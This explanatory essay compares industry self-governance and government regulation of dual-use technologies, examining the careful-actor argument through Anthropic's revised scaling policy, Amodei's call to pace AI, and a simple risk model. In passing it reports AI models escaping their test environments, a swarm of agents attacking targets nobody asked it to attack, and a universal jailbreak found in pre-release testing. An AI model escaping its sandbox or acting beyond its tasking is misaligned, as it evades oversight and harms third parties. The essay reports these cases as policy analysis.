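# Industry self-governance or government rules for dangerous dual-use technologies, and the argument that regulation falls hardest on careful actors

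## Dual-use technologies and the ways of governing them

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge that can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Export-control officials use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses. The wider sense suits biology and computing better, because the harms people fear in those fields could come from a criminal or a laboratory accident as easily as from an army.

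Uranium enrichment is the standard example of a dual-use technology. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent to make fuel for ordinary power stations, and the same kind of machine can raise it to about 90 per cent to make material for bombs. Gene editing, which uses molecular tools to change DNA at a chosen place, lets doctors treat inherited blood diseases, but someone with similar skills could try to make a virus more dangerous.

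Advanced AI models are the newest of the three examples. Companies train them on vast amounts of text, code and images, and they can do a wide range of tasks. A model that finds faults in software can help engineers repair them or help thieves break in. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Narrower systems can also be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe how researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons.

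The examples differ in how easily an outsider can tell good uses from bad. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but nobody can tell from examining an AI model what its users will ask of it. Anderljung and colleagues observe that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also gets in the way of good ones.

### Three meanings of "containing" a technology

When people disagree about whether a dual-use technology can be contained, they often have different dangers in mind.

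One danger is accidental harm, as when a reactor overheats or a virus escapes from a laboratory. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, points to recent cases in which AI models that developers were running internally escaped their test environments. Another danger is deliberate misuse, in which the technology works as designed but someone uses it to do harm, even though the builder may have been careful.

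The remaining danger is that the technology spreads to more people. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. A model can also spread without a leak. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and two years later an outside group had reproduced it and given it away. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could have built it.

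Each danger has its own remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Publishing a model's weights helps against accidents by letting outside researchers look for faults, but it also makes the model available to everyone else. A rule that applies only when a company releases a product does nothing to prevent its theft before release. So the claims that an industry contains its risks well and that nobody can contain its technology may both be true, if the first is about accidents and the second is about spread.

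### From private restraint to treaties

Self-governance means limits that firms or scientists set and police themselves, without legal compulsion. Binding rules are limits that the law sets and the state enforces through inspection, fines, licences or prosecution. State-backed self-regulation falls between the two, with an industry body writing and policing the rules while a government agency can approve, override or punish. The table divides these into six arrangements, from loosest to strictest.

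| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own restraint | The scientist or firm | The same scientist or firm | Nothing, beyond a bad conscience or bad press |
| Industry code | A trade association or group of firms | The members, sometimes a complaints panel | Criticism, perhaps loss of a badge |
| Industry body with sanctions | The body, which its members usually fund | The body's staff or auditors it hires | Contractual fines, suspension, expulsion |
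| State-backed self-regulation | The industry body, subject to a government agency | The body, under the agency's supervision | Fines or expulsion, which the agency can review; the agency can also act itself |
| Statute with inspection | A legislature, and agencies under its authority | Government inspectors, or auditors whom the law requires | Fines, loss of a licence, prosecution |
| International treaty | States, by negotiation | Each government at home, often with international inspectors | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions, loss of trade |

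Public bodies classify forms of regulation slightly differently. *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has four categories: no regulation, self-regulation, co-regulation and statutory regulation. Under co-regulation, unlike self-regulation, a public authority holds legal powers in reserve. *Regulatory forms*, from the ALRC, Australia's law reform commission, describes a continuum. At the least strict end is the advertising code that Australia's national advertisers set up in 1998, under which industry both makes and enforces the rules.

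Industry codes are easy to adopt, which is sometimes a weakness. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey the following year found that they did not fully follow them, according to the OECD's study of consumer schemes, *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015). The White House accord of September 2026 is also near the self-governance end of the range, although a government brokered it, because the companies that signed it promised outside auditors and internal controls but face no legal penalty if they break those promises.

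An industry body with sanctions has more leverage, but that leverage may depend on the government. The National Advertising Division in the United States, for example, relies partly on state backing. It hears disputes about advertisements and recommends changes. When an advertiser ignores a recommendation, the division can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, a government agency with powers of its own.

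The usual model of self-governance with full state backing is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA says it writes rules, examines firms, and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hardly any broker can work outside it, so expulsion may amount to exclusion from the industry, as Frazier points out.

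The balance of power between the SEC and private regulators such as FINRA has shifted over time. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead and the government to hold its power ready but hope never to use it. After gaps emerged in the private bodies' work, Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975, so that more of those bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions needed federal approval or review. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Frazier sees a dilemma in this history. A loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to anyone in public office, but tight supervision brings the procedures and delays that self-regulation exists to avoid.

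The dilemma matters to AI because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA in July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States.

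Statutes vary in how strictly they control dangerous technologies. The US Federal Select Agent Program, an example given by Anderljung and colleagues, requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Some laws only punish breaches, while others require a licence first, as drug laws do by keeping a medicine off the market until its maker has tested it. A statute can also require companies to write safety frameworks but let them decide most of the content, as California's frontier AI law does. That law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

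A treaty binds states, and each state must then bind the people and firms on its territory. Some treaties come with inspectors, such as those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons or those who check civilian nuclear sites under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that violates a treaty may face sanctions, but there is no world police force to make it comply.

The six are ordered by legal compulsion, not by how much they change behaviour. A code that every firm in a small industry follows may change more behaviour than a statute that no inspectors enforce. Rules can also move from one category to another. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and federal regulators later made it mandatory.

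### Why rules fail, and what makes them hold

Firms free ride when they benefit from other firms' restraint, for example through the industry's good reputation, without showing restraint themselves. The OECD notes that firms that stay out of an industry scheme avoid the cost of compliance and may still gain if the scheme keeps formal regulation away. According to Ofcom, self-regulation is unlikely to suit cases where individual companies have reasons not to join, or to join and then not comply.

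Voluntary schemes are also prone to adverse selection among those who do join. The term comes from insurance, where people who expect to fall ill are the keenest buyers. A voluntary scheme similarly attracts the members who most need its good name, often the worst performers. Suppose a town sells landlords a "trusted landlord" sticker for a small fee without inspecting their flats. A landlord with mould on the walls has more reason to buy it than one who already has a queue of happy tenants.

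Capture occurs when a rule-maker comes to serve the firms it should restrain. For example, a town taxi board whose members all own taxis might keep refusing new licences in the name of safety. Public agencies can be captured too. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the risk partly to expertise, since a regulator that understands less than the companies do must rely on what they tell it. Funding can also lead to capture. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that would fund their own evaluators to the issuers of securities that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. To limit capture, FINRA has a board on which public governors outnumber those from the industry, though some critics doubt that it stays independent in practice.

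A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or supplier that everyone needs, so a regulator can control it instead of monitoring every user. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, had between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI had between one and three. This concentration helps regulators only as long as leading models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which Belfield states as an assumption.

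Actors are careful if their work has a low chance of causing harm per unit of work and careless if that chance is high, regardless of how they describe themselves. Displacement is the share of the work careful actors give up because of a rule that careless actors then take over. Reach is the share of careless actors' work that a rule or norm brings up to the careful standard.

Roofing can illustrate both displacement and reach. A town introduces a costly permit for work on steep roofs. Its careful roofers, who always used scaffolding, decide that small jobs no longer pay and turn down ten of them. Roofers who use ladders and have no permit take six of those jobs, and the other four owners put up with leaks, so displacement is 60 per cent. The roofers with ladders were already doing twenty steep roofs a year, and the town's inspectors get them to use scaffolding on five of those, so the rule's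 reach is 25 per cent. Whether the town is safer depends on both figures and on how much more dangerous ladders are than scaffolding.

According to the careful-actor argument, regulation mainly restrains actors who were already careful, and so shifts dangerous work to those who are not. Its defenders expect much of the work to move and the rules to reach few careless actors.

### Two questions, and the main positions

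Debates about dual-use technology tend to conflate two questions: whether industry, the state, or some mixture of the two should write the rules, and whether any rules restrain the people who most need restraining.

Whether industry or government should set the rules is a separate question from whether rules fall hardest on careful actors. If a trade association's code proves ineffective, that is a reason to look for another author or a stronger enforcer, but it does not show that a law would stop a smuggler. If no domestic law can reach a foreign military laboratory, that is no argument for an industry code, which cannot reach it either. The questions do overlap in one respect, since a state can send inspectors to an unwilling firm and a trade association generally cannot.

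Defenders of industry self-governance argue that the people who build a technology should write its rules, because they understand it best and can revise their norms faster than a legislature can. Supporters of binding rules reply that firms will not reliably restrain themselves when doing so is against their interests. Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step but expect it to be insufficient without government enforcement. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) proposes giving self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight.

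Others want to combine industry self-governance with government rules. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) favours a FINRA-style body because AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. But the same newspaper had earlier published an attack on such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. Frazier would have several private bodies develop tests and public agencies control the decisions that can shut a company out of the market.

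Those who argue that regulation falls hardest on careful actors say that rules mostly fail to restrain the people they most need to restrain, and that the most advanced work will pass to the reckless. Believers in chokepoints think a state can restrain even an unwilling developer if it controls something the developer needs. Belfield proposes an agreement under which only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

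## The argument that regulation falls hardest on careful actors

The careful-actor argument has several versions, and evidence for one may not support another. Some people argue that dangerous actors will not obey a rule. Others argue that work forbidden in one country will continue in another. Within the AI industry, the argument is usually that a company that pauses while its rivals continue loses influence over how the technology develops, and may also have to give up safety research that those rivals depend on.

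The claims about disobedience and about other countries are mainly objections to laws, while the claims about stopping alone are objections to voluntary restraint, often made by people who want more laws.

### Only the law-abiding obey

An early statement of this view for AI is *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Responding to a bill for a national commission on AI regulation, the institute argued that large companies have the resources and expertise to develop AI safely, and would damage their reputations if they did not. Hindering them, it said, would most likely leave the technology to unknown and "potentially very dangerous" entities. The institute was worried about China, but at least as concerned about malicious people inside the United States, and it speculated that some pioneers might already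 be working in secret. The institute's *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* adds the complaint that the debate dwells on machines escaping human control and neglects people who would misuse AI on purpose.

The Garrison Center's *AI Regulation*, a libertarian opinion piece, argues more bluntly that if every government on the planet regulates AI, "people who don't care about pesky government regulations will do it." Opponents of encryption controls used much the same reasoning decades earlier.

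Requiring Google to register does not by itself help a secret laboratory grow, even though criminals will not register. The laboratory grows only if it gains something Google gives up, such as engineers or computing power, so anyone making this argument needs to explain how that would happen.

Laws also restrain people who have no intention of obeying them. A law against theft lets the police arrest a thief and makes honest dealers wary of his goods. Rules on a chokepoint such as advanced chips could work the same way, because a seller who follows the law can refuse a buyer who does not. The argument that careless actors will ignore the rules is therefore weaker for training a leading model than for running a finished one that anyone can download.

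The argument also applies less to accidents, which the institute distinguishes from deliberate misuse. A rule that makes Google's or Microsoft's systems less likely to cause accidents is useful even if every criminal ignores it.

### Whoever pauses alone lets others set the pace

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as real help with making biological weapons, Anthropic would have to put matching safeguards in place or stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

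The 2023 text of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

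Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause. The main reason was that the danger to the world depends on all developers rather than any one. If one company paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept that sentence.

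The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It also promises regular Risk Reports on its models and a "roadmap" of public but non-binding safety goals. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry.

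Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving extremely capable models. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other cases.

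Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and would lower them only if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the rewrite besides fear of losing ground. It explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it had no strong evidence that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called security against the most capable state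 hackers "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it partly on other grounds. He thinks companies know too little to choose good binding commitments in advance. He also thinks the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's own risk assessments, because admitting that a model was dangerous could oblige the company to stop. He expects that pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to hire people and raise money. He opposes promising a lone pause, but he does not rule one out in the future.

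### Replies to the new policy

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promise, but he still held the company responsible for breaking it. Many people had relied on the promise, and some had heard from Anthropic staff how firm it was. Oliver Habryka, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka nevertheless called the old policy unworkable and thought that a pause because of it would just have looked like self-sabotage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, wrote that he had never believed in the policy.

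Mowshowitz also points out that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first. Under the second version's exit clause, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if another developer had crossed the threshold or was about to, so that its own contribution to the risk would be small. He fears that pointing to a worse competitor will become an excuse for going ahead with almost anything.

Any company can use this excuse. Suppose four companies each believe that they are the careful one. Each reasons that the others would fill the gap if it paused, so none of them pauses, even if all four would prefer a slower race. The reasoning is sound only for a company that really is more careful than whichever one would overtake it, and a company is a poor judge of how careful it is compared with its rivals.

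Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls such a situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all cooperated. Karnofsky doubts that the label fits AI at present. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an offer to slow down provided everyone else does will not be enough, and someone will have to compel those companies to slow down.

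Williams and Freund viewed the new policy rather negatively at first, but came to see it more positively. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they also recognized that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a published report is a much weaker one. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and may now weaken them. Williams and Freund also argue that if no company can safely act alone, Anthropic ought by its own logic to push harder for regulation that covers them all.

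Anthropic accepts at least the premise of this argument and asks for regulation because of it, while others use the argument to oppose regulation. In version 3.0, the company writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant developer, perhaps through national regulation.

The evidence for its central prediction was thin, however. By Anthropic's own account, no responsible developer had yet paused alone and lost ground to less careful ones. The prediction may still be correct, and a company that waited for proof might wait too long. But it was a forecast of competitors' behaviour by a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

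### Amodei's call for a slowdown, and China

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the slowing should begin.

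Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

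He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He does not mean a halt to training. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time because the models of the day were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

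Anthropic immediately committed to one part of the plan, giving a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the company. Amodei also wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. He wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones too, to the extent that it can be verified.

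Evaluators need not slow a company down much. The parts of the plan that would slow a company substantially all depend on other companies or on governments, so the essay is consistent with version 3.0. Amodei wants the field to slow down together and does not propose that Anthropic slow down alone. He also does not want to wait for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel because laws take time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the dangers of a commercial race but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public.

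A prominent objection was that China would catch up. President Trump said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted "to keep it that way" because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Garrison Center had already argued more generally that work moves to laxer countries: "If Chinese researchers can't legally do it, Swiss researchers will do it." John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that calls for a slowdown had little effect while both governments had such strong incentives to keep going.

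Amodei concedes much of this. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres outside China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, had called access to such chips and tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

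A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Under Amodei's plan, the controls that would protect an American lead during a slowdown also make it harder to win the Chinese cooperation he eventually wants.

How much the United States can slow down without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which it equated to a lead of one to two years. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote after Amodei's essay that China was too far behind for pacing to threaten the West's position. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the 2025 estimate still held and China kept going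 at the same speed, a slowdown that long could use up the entire lead.

China might not keep its current pace if American companies slowed down. mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that tools for slowing American companies would probably also slow the open models that developers elsewhere release, though the author calls this speculation. Tighter chip controls might have a similar effect. Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models, and a developer that cannot get more of it cannot easily take over work that others give up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing down in the US is quite valuable despite the threat from China.

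The objection is also ambiguous between a concern about power and a concern about carelessness. Trump's remarks are about which country wins, and someone could fear a Chinese lead even if Chinese laboratories were exceptionally careful, because of what the Chinese government might do with the technology. That concern is serious, but the objection supports the careful-actor argument only if Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to cause harm per unit of work. A national lead in computing power isn't evidence either way on that question.

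### The careful also do the safety research

In version 3.0, Anthropic also claimed that if it paused alone, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". The reasoning seems to be that researchers need to study the most capable models, because the most important faults may not appear in weaker ones. Only companies near the frontier have such models and the money to study them. If the careful companies fall behind, less safety research gets done, and their rivals lose methods they could have copied.

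AI developers do copy one another's safety methods. Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons, and it reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. If a careful company paused its work, other developers would lose a source of new safety methods, which would make their work more dangerous even if they took over none of its business.

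Amodei's essay compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, which suggests that researchers do need advanced models. But he also calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, a company could stop making its models more capable and still keep its safety researchers busy for a long time. The AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown also frees computing power, which companies could use for safety research or for serving paying customers. The paused company's safety research would suffer later, once its models no longer resembled the leading ones or its income could no longer pay for the work.

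### The argument as arithmetic

A simple calculation helps show what has to be true for a rule to backfire. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it does not appear in any of the works above.

Let C be the amount of careful work and K the amount of careless work. Each unit of careful work carries a hazard a, and each unit of careless work carries a larger hazard b. Before there is any rule, total risk is

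Ca + Kb

A rule then leads careful actors to give up a share d of their work. Displacement is s, so careless actors take on sdC extra units. Reach is e, and it applies to all careless work, including the work that has moved. The average hazard of careless work falls from b to b − e(b − a), and total risk becomes

C(1 − d)a + (K + sdC)(b − e(b − a))

Suppose there are 80 units of careful work with a hazard of 1 per unit and 20 units of careless work with a hazard of 5 per unit. Total risk is 80 + 100 = 180. A rule then causes careful actors to give up 20 units, and careless actors take over half of those, leaving 60 careful units and 30 careless ones. If the rule reaches none of the careless work, risk rises to 60 + 150 = 210. Suppose instead that any careless work it reaches becomes as safe as careful work. If it reaches a quarter of careless work, the average hazard of that work falls to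 4 and total risk returns to 180. If it reaches half, total risk falls to 150.

The table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies displacement and reach. Anything above 180 means that the rule has made matters worse.

| Displacement (s) | No reach (e = 0) | Reach of a quarter (e = 0.25) | Reach of half (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 140 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 156 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 210 | 180 | 150 |
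| 1 | 260 | 220 | 180 |

When reach is zero, the rule removes dC units of work with hazard a and adds sdC units with hazard b. It therefore increases the total hazard whenever s is greater than a/b, which is 0.2 in this example. If careless work is five times as dangerous as careful work, the rule does net harm once careless actors take up more than a fifth of the abandoned work. Defenders of the careful-actor argument are right that displacement need not be large to matter.

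But a rule may not need much reach either. Setting risk before and after the rule equal gives the reach at which it breaks even:

e = dC(sb − a) / ((K + sdC)(b − a))

With the original numbers this is 0.25. If the rule costs careful actors only 5 per cent of their work and not 25, the break-even reach drops to about 0.07. A rule that is cheap for the careful can do some good with quite poor enforcement, while an expensive one needs a great deal more. (A single figure for d hides differences among the careful, since small firms may bear more of the cost.)

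In this model, the argument can be answered however reckless the careless actors are. The break-even reach in the example never rises above one third, no matter how large b becomes. Ten units have moved to careless actors, who now do 30 units in all, so bringing a third of those up to the careful standard cancels the move. Greater recklessness makes displacement worse, but it also increases the benefit of each careless unit the rule reaches.

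### What follows for voluntary restraint

Now suppose there is no rule, and the careful actors voluntarily give up the same quarter of their work. Displacement may be just as large, but reach is zero because their decision doesn't oblige anyone else to change. Risk goes to 210 and stays there unless the industry can punish those who carry on as before, for instance by expelling them from a body they cannot work without.

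The careful-actor argument is therefore at least as strong against unilateral self-restraint as it is against law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute praised large companies for leading the way on principles of AI ethics and governance. Those principles do not restrain a secret laboratory, whereas a law can at least authorise a search. The law keeps this advantage against a laboratory abroad only if the state controls a chokepoint.

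One reply is that careful companies can influence others by example. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. This is some influence without punishment, but a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by copying a pause. We also can't infer much from this example about a company that would welcome a rival's pause. The problem doesn't arise when restraint requires a company to give up almost nothing, because there is little or no abandoned work for others to take over.

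Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, made a related point about conscience and population growth in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose a government asks people to have fewer children for the common good. People with a strong conscience comply, and the rest have larger families. If children tend to take after their parents, the appeal gradually eliminates conscience from the population. Hardin started from much the same observation as the opponents of AI rules but came to the opposite conclusion. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

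If restraint is costly, markets may select among companies much as natural selection does among organisms. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which restraint need not be costly and a company can build carefully and still succeed. Anthropic's commercial success counts in his favour. But competition can also lead companies to abandon their promises. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls that Anthropic employees assured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After the company abandoned that idea, the case for trusting it rested on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has not survived in its original form either.

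### What the sum leaves out

The sum holds the hazard of careful work fixed, but many rules aim to make that work safer. Suppose careless actors ignore the rule in the example completely, but it halves the hazard of each remaining unit of careful work, from 1 to 0.5. The 60 careful units then contribute 30 instead of 60, which brings total risk back to 180, so the rule breaks even without changing what careless actors do.

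The sum also adds hazards together, which is reasonable for chemical spills or roofing accidents but misleading where a single event does all the damage. If ten careless laboratories each have an independent 30 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model that nobody can recall, the chance that at least one does so is about 97 per cent. A rule that makes five of them perfectly safe lowers it only to about 83 per cent, a much smaller reduction than a simple sum would suggest. But an eleventh careless laboratory would raise the chance only from 97 to 98 per cent, so displacement matters less as well. When a single release does all the damage, a rule's value depends mainly on whether it can reach nearly everyone.

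Finally, the actors people call careful may not be careful. If the hazard of their work is 4 rather than 1, total risk before the rule is 320 + 100 = 420. The same rule, with the same displacement and no reach, lowers it to 240 + 150 = 390, because moving work from a fairly dangerous company to a slightly more dangerous one adds little risk, and half of the abandoned work never happens. Reputation is a weak guide to which case applies. Amodei himself writes that incidents like the one involving OpenAI's agents, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

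## The case for industry self-governance

A company that holds back alone may only lose ground to its rivals. If a whole industry agrees on limits and can enforce them, fewer careless competitors are left to take over the abandoned work. Defenders of self-governance think an industry can often set and enforce such limits better than a government can. Most of them still want some law. Some, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expect the state to make the industry's standards compulsory once they have been shown to work.

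### Knowledge and speed

Many of the people who could design a good safety test for frontier AI work for the companies whose models need testing. The Council on Foreign Relations expects such people to be the scarcest resource for any oversight body, and notes that their expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. The US government has had trouble finding someone to lead its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic, and excluding everyone from the industry would leave few experts to hire.

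Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that companies usually learn to govern a technology before legislators do. DeepMind consulted more than thirty outside experts before it released AlphaFold. Microsoft's committee for sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis claims that the European Union's AI Act copied the firms' own system "almost intact". If so, even government-written rules depend on what the industry has already worked out.

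But governments can gain expertise if they pay for it and companies give them access. Gadinis himself mentions that Britain's government-run AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a general way to get past a model's safeguards.

The argument from speed is stronger. AI tests go out of date quickly, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one. Hassabis suggests revising them about every three months, which no legislature could do by statute. Illinois has adopted annual independent audits of AI developers, but they begin only in 2028, according to Tam. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its safety policy from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026.

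A company can loosen its rules just as quickly as it can tighten them, and version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Quick revision helps the public only if someone outside the company can object when a change weakens the rules.

### A shared reputation

When the public cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one firm damages them all. Each then has a reason to watch the others. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for this reason after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference that people get "very scared" at any implication that some in the industry might not do the right thing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk proposed having competing laboratories test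 one another's models before release. Rivals would have the knowledge and the motive to find faults, though they might also exaggerate them or agree to go easy on one another.

Restraint can even increase earnings. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia who reduced their catch limits. More lobsters survived to breed, and the fishermen earned more for less work. AI companies have a harder problem, because a company that delays a model bears most of the burden itself, and its competitors can benefit from the delay without holding back their own models.

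The Tuck essay puts sanctions first among the conditions for success, followed by impartial checks, usually by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. Sanctions are hard to arrange because competitors who punish one another may break antitrust law. Effective schemes often rely on outside pressure, such as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

### Standards that cross borders

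A national law has little hold over firms abroad, but a private standard can apply wherever companies or their customers agree to use it. Gadinis gives the example of accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years the committee remained a professional club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry that paid for it, and its members gave up their jobs with accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

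But the accountants' success owed much to governments. The SEC's refusal forced the reform, and national laws require companies to follow the standards. A private body wrote rules that many countries could accept, but it could not have made a reluctant company use them.

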